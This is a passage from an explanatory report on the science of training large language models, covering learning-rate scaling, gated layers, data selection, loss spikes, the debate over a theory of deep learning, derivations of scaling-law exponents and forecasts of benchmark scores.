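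Zhou and colleagues also compared the two methods. They fitted their law to models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and tuned a 2-billion-parameter model for µP. They extended µP with later rules for depth, weight decay and longer training. They then used each method to train mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models with the fitted learning rate did better on exam questions in English and Chinese. This is evidence against relying on µP for long runs, though the added rules could be at fault rather than µP itself.

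Developers still use both approaches. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on a video model, credits µP with reducing the cost of tuning, after a check on models with 30 million to 1 billion parameters. For language models, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) lists fitted laws based on model size, compute, loss, or model size and data together.

A fitted or borrowed setting can rest on little evidence. For its largest model, the K2 Team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a run of similar length. The team scaled this batch down for three small models and compared it with one half as large. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. The loss on held-out text fell by 1.1 per cent in one model and 0.4 per cent in another, and rose by 0.1 per cent in the third. The team halved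 the batch for the large run.

### Architecture by trial

These models share an architecture, the Transformer, in which layers that relate tokens to one another alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated layer starts by multiplying the input by two matrices instead of one. It passes one set of results through a simple function, then multiplies the two sets together number by number, so that one set can strengthen or suppress each value in the other.

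In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared eight types of feed-forward layer in otherwise similar models. He made the gated layers narrower so that every model had the same number of parameters and used the same compute.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| GLU, the original gate | 1.663 |
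| Bilinear gate | 1.648 |
| ReGLU gate | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU gate | 1.636 |
| GEGLU gate | 1.633 |

All five gated layers that Shazeer tested beat all three ungated ones. In shorter runs that Shazeer repeated four times, the loss typically varied by less than 0.01, so the larger gains were probably not due to chance. Shazeer gave no reason for the improvement and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Developers adopted gated layers anyway, and all six K2-Horizon models use SwiGLU, a gated layer.

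Many other proposed changes did not work as well when tested. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compares a long list of changes under common conditions. The standard model finished with a loss of 1.865, and gated versions finished between 1.807 and 1.834. The Evolved Transformer finished at 1.890, worse than the standard model. The ReGLU model had a lower loss than the standard model but answered fewer web questions correctly.

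Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) published a theoretical account of gating, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, six years after Shazeer's trial. For two-layer networks, they calculated the condition number, which measures how much a network's learning speed varies between patterns. For n examples with d input values each, gating reduces it from the order of n/d to n/d², so training should be faster. In experiments on GPT-2 and an image model, gating did speed up training but hardly changed the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The calculation applies to the kernel regime, a limit in which a network's internal features barely change during training. The features of language models do change, and µP is designed to keep them changing, so the calculation does not directly describe the models that developers build.

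Theory can also suggest a design that developers then have to test. The K2-Horizon team wanted the gate in one model's attention layers to be able to amplify a signal as well as weaken it, because an earlier proof about the power of gated attention required this. The usual gate cannot exceed 1 and starts at about 0.5, which halves the signal, so the team chose a function that starts at 1 and has no upper limit. The resulting model came within 1.2 to 3.7 points of a dense model on four benchmarks while using a seventh as many parameters per token. But it also used a mixture of experts in its feed-forward layers and differed from the dense model in another part of its attention layers, so the comparison does not show how much the new gate contributed.

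Developers copy many other choices. The K2 Team took the depth, width and number of attention heads of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. It also used the AdamW optimiser, a version of Adam, with the standard values of 0.9 and 0.95 for the two settings that control how quickly past corrections lose influence.

### Choosing the training text

No theory predicts which collection of web pages will produce the better model, so developers usually rank the candidates by training small models on them, as the Olmo team did. This works only if the ranking stays the same at a larger size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of the training data, with three random seeds for each combination. That made 1,050 models, though the team stopped many of the repeat runs early.

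One study trained models on 25 datasets and compared their average scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so a developer who trusted the small models would choose the worse dataset in about 60 of them. Many of these mistakes probably make little difference, because the ranking is least reliable when two datasets give similar results. Even at 1 billion parameters, changing the random seed could shift scores by about 2 percentage points.

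Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models of several small sizes and used them to predict the best dataset at 1 billion parameters. None of the eight methods they tried led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. The K2 Team nevertheless chose its data by predicted scores at full scale, which led it to a mix with more web text. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the large models in the DataDecide experiment were only about seven times the size of the 150-million-parameter ones. The K2 Team had to predict across a much larger gap in size, where rankings have more chance to change. But nobody trained the 375-billion-parameter model on the rejected mixes, so there is no way to check whether the team chose well.

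Reliability also depends on the test. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, using a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the larger runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost the only predictors that beat chance were partly trained copies of the larger models.

### Sudden jumps in the loss

Even with well-chosen settings, the loss can jump in the middle of a run. Google saw such spikes while training PaLM in 2022. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skipped some of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of other large models of that time, including Meta's OPT-175B, made similar fixes or adjusted the learning rate. The developers found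 these fixes by trial and error, and although the fixes saved the runs, they didn't show why the loss had jumped.

Failures at that size were too expensive for most researchers to reproduce. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They studied two known problems, both involving logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities or weights. Attention logits determine how much each token draws on the others, and they can grow until a token draws on only one. Output logits, the scores for each possible next token, can drift to very negative values, which happened even in a model with 2.4 million parameters.

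Researchers had already diagnosed both problems in larger models and fixed each by restraining the quantity that was growing. One fix, qk-layernorm, rescales the vectors used to calculate attention logits. The other, z-loss, adds a small penalty when output logits stray too far. Both worked in the small models too. With qk-layernorm, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate they tested. They also measured how attention logits grew across smaller models, predicted that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it. µP kept the best learning rate steady but did not remove the need for qk-layernorm. The study dealt with runs that slowly went wrong, not with sudden spikes.

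In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it was unclear why drifting output logits would do any harm. Chen and colleagues trace the damage to rounding. Many developers store numbers in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, logits of 0.2 and 0.7 are easy to tell apart, but if both drift up by 256, the computer rounds them both to 256, so the model can no longer give one token a higher probability than the other.

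Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models failed sooner when the output layer used lower precision, and with 32-bit arithmetic they did not fail for as long as the team trained them. Existing fixes, including z-loss, all kept the rounding error small. Earlier mathematical work had shown that Adam causes the drift by rescaling each weight's correction separately, so the team replaced Adam in the output layer with a simpler optimiser that does not do this. This prevented the failures. An existing fix, which removes the average drift from the output layer after every update, targets the same cause. But the team provoked the failures with unusually high learning rates, and the main tests left out weight decay, a setting that delays failure. Failures in large commercial runs may have other causes.

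Several other explanations for loss spikes have not been ruled out. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* illustrates one with a two-parameter model. Its loss forms a curved valley, steep in some places and shallow in others. Where the valley is steep, each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the opposite side. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, then the model settles in a shallower part. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open question. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes spikes to the optimiser's running measure of past corrections, which can lag behind a sudden change. Lowering one of the optimiser's settings from the common value of 0.999 makes this measure adjust faster, and doing so reduced spikes in models with up to 187 million parameters.

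The K2 Team used 0.95 for that setting and still had many spikes. Its published training logs give an unusually full record of them. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent level by more than five times its usual fluctuation. During pre-training, the 375-billion-parameter model had 154 spikes in the training that led to the final model and another 222 in training that the team later discarded. The team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, and the longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

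Neither the data nor the size of the model alone explains the pattern of spikes. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same text in the same order, but the smaller one had 403 spikes on its final path and the larger one had 100. The team suspects that keeping the learning rate high throughout pre-training caused many of the late spikes. In its smallest model, the only one whose learning rate fell during pre-training, 91 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run, compared with between 43 and 67 per cent in the other models.

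One episode also suggests that skipping bad data may not be enough. Near step 199,555 of the large model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted repeatedly from a checkpoint just before the jump, and in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked there again. When the team restarted from a checkpoint about 3,500 steps earlier, training passed the same point without trouble. If the order of the text stayed the same, the state of the model must have contributed to the spike. Chen and colleagues also found that, in small models, skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next one.

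More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The team's monitoring software restarted the run more than 40 times from the same checkpoint, and the run got past the spikes only after a rollback to an earlier one. The K2 Team also checked whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the corrections to the model, could be used to predict spikes. It rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, so late that the team thinks the rise may be part of the spike itself.

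## Does any theory predict training from first principles?

Nobody can yet calculate the loss of a large language model from its architecture, its training text and its update rule. Theorists have derived smaller results, such as how the learning rate should change with a network's width. In 2026 one group calculated how steeply the loss of small models falls as they are trained on more text. Since before large language models existed, researchers have disagreed about whether such results will lead to a general theory.

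### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly.

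Alchemists made some real discoveries. They also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases, according to Rahimi, quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. People who work only by trial and error can hold both true and false beliefs for a long time, because they can't tell from a good result which of their habits produced it. Rahimi thought this way of working was acceptable for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had become too important to society for developers to rely on it.

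Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given them up. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the charge insulting and wrong. He pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

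LeCun also thought that insisting on theory does harm. Neural networks have no mathematical guarantee that training will reach a good solution. For more than ten years, researchers neglected them in favour of methods with such guarantees, even though the networks often worked well. He feared that talk of alchemy would encourage the same mistake.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what the best builders knew by intuition. According to Live Science, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether it still works.

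LeCun's examples are a reason for patience, but they also show what a theory can add. Decades after James Watt improved the steam engine, Sadi Carnot worked out the highest efficiency possible for any engine running between two given temperatures, a limit that engineers could not have established by building more engines.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen suggests that people call deep learning alchemy, but rarely medicine, because deep learning researchers often can't tell where to look for an explanation. Doctors also use treatments they don't fully understand, but other sciences can usually assign a question to one level, such as the atom or the cell. In a neural network, the cause of some behaviour might be individual units, the interaction of layers, the training procedure, the data or a mixture of these. Few deep learning theories work far from the settings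 where researchers developed them, but Nguyen names two exceptions, scaling laws and the mathematics behind µP.

### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory of scaling laws would have to explain why the loss follows a power law and give the exponent, which determines how quickly the loss falls. Simon and colleagues call calculating exponents from first principles a decisive test. Many theories explain the power law, because power laws are easy to produce. But until 2026 none had calculated the exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026).

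One family of theories starts from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a theory of this kind in 2020, and Yasaman Bahri and colleagues developed the idea further. A simple version treats learning as drawing a smooth surface through known points. With N parameters, a network can divide a d-dimensional space into about N patches, each with a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width. Squaring the error to get the loss gives

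loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Using sixteen times as many parameters reduces the loss to a sixteenth in four dimensions, but lowers it by only about a quarter in forty.

The calculation assumes that the data have a definite dimension and that the network uses its parameters efficiently. Kaplan's measured exponent of 0.076 would correspond to about 53 dimensions. A researcher who wanted to predict the exponent would need to measure the dimension of language without using the loss curve. Text is a string of separate tokens with no obvious dimension, so the researcher would probably have to estimate it from the lists of numbers that a trained network uses to represent text.

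Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023. They suggested that a model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that some skills are useful far more often than others. Closing a bracket might be a common skill, and naming the author of an obscure novel a rare one. If the skills are numbered from the most to the least common, the model assumes that the text calls for skill k with a frequency proportional to

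k^−(α+1)

Suppose that the network learns the common skills first and pays the same penalty whenever it needs a skill that it lacks. After it has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

Σ k^−(α+1) for k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

The loss therefore falls as n^−α. If α is 0.5, for example, a network with the 100 most common skills lacks the required skill 7.6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 skills the figure is 0.77 per cent, so a hundred times as many skills reduce the loss about tenfold. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it is an average over thousands of skills.

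If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as N^−α. To learn a skill, a network needs some minimum number of examples of it. In D tokens of text, skill k comes up about D × k^−(α+1) times, so the rarest skill the network can learn has k proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This simple version therefore makes the testable prediction that the exponent for parameters determines the exponent for data, and that the data exponent is smaller.

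| Fitted law | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data implied by the skills model | Exponent for data as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann's | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann's original constants come fairly close to the theory's prediction, but Kaplan's law and the corrected version of Hoffmann's both have a larger exponent for data than for parameters. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the general idea than against the assumption that all skills take the same resources to learn, and the fitted constants are uncertain. Mathematicians have proved that the idea holds in some artificial settings, including simple memory networks. But there is no agreed list of the skills in a language and their frequencies, so researchers have to estimate α from the loss curve that the theory is supposed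 to explain.

Maloney and colleagues (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, reach a similar result without using the idea of skills. Their model generates artificial data whose patterns vary in strength according to a power law, and as a result the loss of a simplified network trained on the data also follows a power law. Because they can solve the model exactly in the limit of large datasets and networks, they can also tell where the law for the loss fails. The loss stops improving once the data contain no weaker patterns left to learn.

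In both of these theories, the power law is already in the data, but other researchers suggest that it need not be. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In 2025 Liu and colleagues showed that this overlap can produce a power law even if the features do not follow one. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so the interference between features halves each time the layers double in width.

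If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as m³, and the loss from interference falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to Hoffmann's fitted exponent of 0.34, and the agreement is striking because the 1/3 is derived without fitting a loss curve. But Hoffmann's team had published its figure three years before the derivation, and a network of fixed depth would give 1/2 instead. In another study that Cagnetta and colleagues cite, networks trained on random walks through a graph also showed power laws, although the data had no obvious power law.

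All of these mechanisms might operate at once. Each can produce the general shape of a loss curve, so matching that shape is not enough to tell them apart.

### A slope calculated from text

Cagnetta and colleagues start from two measurements of the training text. They consider a model that has plenty of parameters and compute and is limited only by the amount of text.

The first measurement is how strongly two tokens n positions apart are related. In a children's story, the word "dragon" makes "fire" more likely a few words later, but has less effect a hundred words later. The strength of this relation falls roughly as n^−β. The second is how much a reader's uncertainty about the next token falls as they see more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens in view, the uncertainty above its minimum falls as n^−γ.

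A model can only learn relations that stand out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces apparent relations with a strength of about 1/√P. A real relation at distance n is therefore visible only if n^−β is larger than P^(−1/2), which means that the longest useful distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If a model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss depends on what it would gain from seeing further back. Putting n* into the second law gives

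loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured both quantities for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Cut in loss above the floor from ten times as much text | 35 per cent | 28 per cent |

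On TinyStories, a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to double the distance over which it can use earlier words.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models of two common designs on different amounts of text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. In a more demanding test, they plotted a separate curve for how well the models predicted a token from the previous 1, 2, 3 or more tokens. When they rescaled the curves using only β and γ, nearly all of the curves fell on top of one another. A theory that matched the exponent by luck would be unlikely to pass this second test.

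The team describes the formula as having no free parameters. It did not fit β or γ to the curve of loss against data, but it did need trained models to find γ. Counting how often every possible sequence occurs would take far too much text, so the team measured how the errors of models from its largest runs fell with more context. Several model designs gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A developer would still have to train at least one good model on a text collection before using the formula to predict the slope for that collection.

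Choosing β also took some judgement. On WikiText, the relation between tokens weakens at one rate over short distances and another over long ones. The team used the rate for distances up to about 32 tokens, because its models could not yet use longer distances, and ignored a bump at around 10 tokens. For one design on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, which is outside the measured range, and the team did not explain why.

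The result relies heavily on the assumption that learning is fast within the useful distance. The team checked this at short distances and found that errors there did shrink faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, so the result depends on the network as well as the text. If the assumption holds for all the deep architectures in use, switching between them could lower the loss curve, but making it steeper would require a different kind of learner.

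The useful distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism still determines their loss. The formula also gives only the slope of the loss curve. To predict the final loss, a developer also needs the height of the curve, which comes from measured runs, and the effect of the number of parameters, which this theory leaves out.

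### The case for a coming theory

Simon and 13 colleagues published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* in April 2026. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how things move, and offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging.

Theorists can calculate exactly how the weights of some simplified networks change during training, such as networks with many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, much as ordinary networks often learn simple rules before complicated ones. Theorists can also replace a network with a linear approximation around its starting weights and accurately predict the approximation's error on new data. But the approximation keeps the network's internal features fixed, so it often needs far more data than a real network.

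Very large networks can be simpler to analyse than medium-sized ones, just as a gas with countless molecules obeys a simple law. As a network's width grows towards infinity, its internal features either stay fixed during training or keep changing, depending on how theorists scale the weights. Simon and colleagues describe a widespread but unproven belief that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. A benefit that comes only from finite size would refute it.

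Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement, and scaling laws are only the best known. Another concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. For a single parameter x in a bowl with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η gives

new x = (1 − ηs) × old x

If s is greater than 2/η, each step lands further from the bottom than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. Each step multiplies x by −0.9 at a curvature of 190, so the swings shrink, and by −1.1 at 210, so they grow.

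In experiments with three kinds of network on small photographs, the greatest curvature rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed there. The calculation above gives this value without fitting anything to the experiments. Later theorists worked out that real networks stay near the limit instead of breaking down because the growing swings push them towards flatter regions. They still can't explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks. The experiments also used all the training data in every step, which would be impractical for a language model.

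The fourth kind of evidence is the theory of hyperparameters. Besides µP, this theory includes a rule for the simplest optimiser. If the batch size doubles, doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps will keep training on nearly the same path. For Adam and similar optimisers, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, though the degree of similarity depends on the measure used. Such regularities are a reason to look for a simple explanation, and Simon and colleagues take them as a sign that one exists, but the regularities themselves don't provide it.

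The group agrees with Rahimi that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". It writes that, at present, "no framework can robustly predict the observed exponents" in advance from the data and architecture in realistic settings, and it treats the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as a step in that direction.

### Objections to the theory

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including the complaint that theorists have had decades and failed. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, and that researchers now have large systems to experiment on and more colleagues from physics and neuroscience. They add that other major sciences took several decades to develop.

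Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model. The group accepts that a full account will take a long time, but argues that theories of small parts can be useful before then. Besides µP, it cites new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the main advances, with AI's help, though some people expect AI systems to work out the theory first. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow. This holds even if an AI system finds the theory first, because human overseers would still have to understand it.

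Critics of the paper accept that some theory will emerge, but doubt it will be as broad or useful as the title suggests. They object that theorists have mostly recovered facts that experimenters already knew. They grant that µP is an exception, but point out that developers could have found its main rules by experiment or with a very simple model. They also report that engineers who train language models find little use for the rest of the theory.

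The evidence supports much of this criticism. Kaplan's team found its power laws without a theory, and other teams have fitted learning-rate rules to small training runs, with results that match µP or do better. A theory could still be useful if it showed where a measured rule fails, as with Hooke's law. Maloney and colleagues' model does this for artificial data, but no theory has yet produced a tested prediction of where a large language model's scaling law will fail.

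Other researchers argue that theorists have focused on networks when they should have been studying data. A network can learn correctly labelled photographs and then recognise new ones. The same network, trained the same way, can also memorise photographs with random labels, but then it learns nothing that applies to new photographs, so the difference has to come from the data. On this view, theorists have made real progress on networks but still struggle to explain frontier models because they lack a theory of what language contains.

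Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both kinds of theory, and the evidence supports this. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that deep networks can learn simple artificial grammars that shallow networks and fixed-feature methods fail to learn from the same examples. Their own formula takes its numbers from the text but holds only for a network that quickly learns to use nearby words. We could not tell from a theory of data which networks meet that condition.

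There may also be no short explanation that people could understand. Nguyen raises this possibility for the computations inside a trained network. It seems less likely for loss, which follows a simple curve over many orders of magnitude and so probably has a fairly simple cause.

### Averages and particular models

Even a complete version of learning mechanics would describe averages. Simon and colleagues aim to predict quantities such as the loss, which combine the effects of many weights and examples, and they warn that no one has found a simple law for most such quantities. They compare their subject to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. By that comparison, learning mechanics could apply to every network and still not be a practical way to predict what a particular model will do.

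The theories of scaling have the same limit. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues can predict how fast a model's average error falls, but not whether the model will be able to name the author of a particular book. The skills model ranks skills by frequency without identifying any of them, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether skill number 5,000 is translating Welsh or writing a convincing fraudulent email. To place a particular skill in the ranking, someone would have to identify it and measure how often the training text requires it.

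Behaviour also depends on post-training, which these theories of loss do not cover. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a language model so little that the straight-line approximation nearly holds, which might make that stage easier to analyse. Simon and colleagues leave open whether the kinds of network that theorists can solve will be useful for analysing reinforcement learning.

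## Can benchmark scores be forecast before training?

Developers can forecast some benchmark scores before they train a large model, though less reliably than they can forecast its loss. They do best with averages over many tests. On single tests, some published forecasts have come within 1 per cent of the result, and others have been off by around 80 per cent. Most of these forecasts are for base models, not the post-trained models that the public uses.

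### From compute to a score

A developer can forecast a benchmark score directly by extending a curve of scores against compute, as with loss. Alternatively, the developer can predict the large model's loss and then convert it into a score using a second curve, fitted to models whose loss and score are already known.

Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. It first related compute to the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into the share of questions answered correctly, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

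The curve flattens at both ends because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right by luck, and no model can score above 100 per cent. For a test with four choices per question, an invented curve might be

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 2)))

where L is the loss and the score is a percentage. The table shows what happens if the developer predicts a loss that is 0.04 too high.

| Actual loss | Actual score | Forecast score |
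|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 26 | 26 |
| 2.00 | 63 | 55 |
| 1.60 | 99 | 98 |

The error barely changes the score forecast at either end of the curve, but throws it off by more than 7 points in the middle. An error of 0.2 per cent, like the one in Marin's forecast of loss, would throw it off by less than a point even there. If the loss forecast is that accurate, most of the risk of a wrong score forecast comes from the second curve.

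Suppose all the small models have a loss of about 2.4 and score about 26 per cent. For these models, a curve centred on a loss of 1.9 would predict scores less than a point lower than a curve centred on 2.0. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score in this range by about 1.4 points, so the developer could not tell which curve was right. But for a large model with a loss of 1.9, the curve centred on 2.0 predicts 80 per cent and the other predicts 63.

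### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval directly from compute. Each HumanEval problem asks for a short Python function, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that its smaller models approximately followed

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. None of the models in the fit used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

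Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes early progress on hard problems easier to see. Suppose that a model solves an easy problem on 90 per cent of attempts and a hard one on 1 per cent, and a larger model raises the pass rate on the hard problem to 10 per cent. The average pass rate increases only from 45.5 to 50 per cent. The average natural logarithm rises from −2.36 to −1.20, about halfway to its maximum of zero.

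This method only works if the small models sometimes solve the problems. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and measuring a very low one takes a huge number of attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It suspected that the same law held for the remaining problems but could not check.

For the forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result is very close to the predicted curve. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

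OpenAI formed the groups without using GPT-4's results, so its preregistered forecasts were a fair test over a very large gap in compute. But the forecasts excluded problems that small models almost never solve, for which a forecast would have been most informative. The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the score. Pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent on two problems give the same average logarithm as 30 and 30, but the first pair averages 50 per cent and the second 30. OpenAI's report contains no forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67 per cent.

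### Good averages and erratic tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They forecast scores in two steps and used this equation for the second:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here the error is the share of questions a model gets wrong, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The team forecast the results of the 6.9-billion-parameter models using small models that took a twentieth of the compute. The table shows how far each forecast was from the actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

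| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29.0 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.6 | 25.7 | 82.0 |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.94 |

For example, if a model gets 30 per cent of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 82 per cent means the forecast is off by about 25 points. The average across tests is much easier to predict, probably because models improve early on some tests and late on others, so the irregularities partly cancel.

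The 0.05 per cent result was partly luck, since the same method missed by nearly 3 per cent on RefinedWeb. It also depended heavily on the largest model. When Gadre and colleagues removed that model from the fit of error to loss, the miss on RedPajama grew from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. They had not needed it to forecast the loss. In total, the models used to forecast the score took about eleven times as much compute as those used to forecast the loss.

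Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tests from which Gadre's team had selected its 17. They found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend, or got worse over part or all of the range.

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. To compare models with different training data, researchers need to measure loss on a common text. On CoQA, a set of questions that follow on from one another like a conversation, models trained on RedPajama scored better at a given loss than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on web text from C4, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

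This reversal probably comes from the code in RedPajama. A model trained on RedPajama can have a low loss on code without being any better at conversation, so it looks worse than a C4 model with the same loss on code. A developer using the two-step method to choose training data could therefore choose a different dataset just by changing the text used to measure loss.

### Straight from compute to a score

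Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, argue that developers can avoid some of these problems by leaving out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, for 130 experiments in all, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter fixed at 20, the scores followed

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is compute, A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is the share of correct answers. On multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted the score for guessing, so that chance became 0 and a perfect score remained 1. If guessing gives 25 per cent, for instance, a raw score of 62.5 per cent becomes 0.5.

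This equation also gives an S-shaped curve. If ten times as much compute halves −log Q, three successive tenfold increases raise an adjusted score of 20 per cent to 45, 67 and then 82 per cent. The equation resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but it uses the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms, so a developer can calculate the average score from it.

The team fitted the equation to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. Average errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

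Krajewski and colleagues compared this direct method with two versions of the two-step method. The direct forecasts missed by 2.0 per cent of the score on average, and the two-step forecasts by 6.4 and 6.7 per cent. Another table in the paper gives the direct law's average error as 4.7 per cent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The team attributes the two-step method's larger misses to errors in the first step, which the second step can magnify. On the harder ARC-Challenge science questions, one two-step fit matched the smaller models better than a more flexible direct curve did, but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

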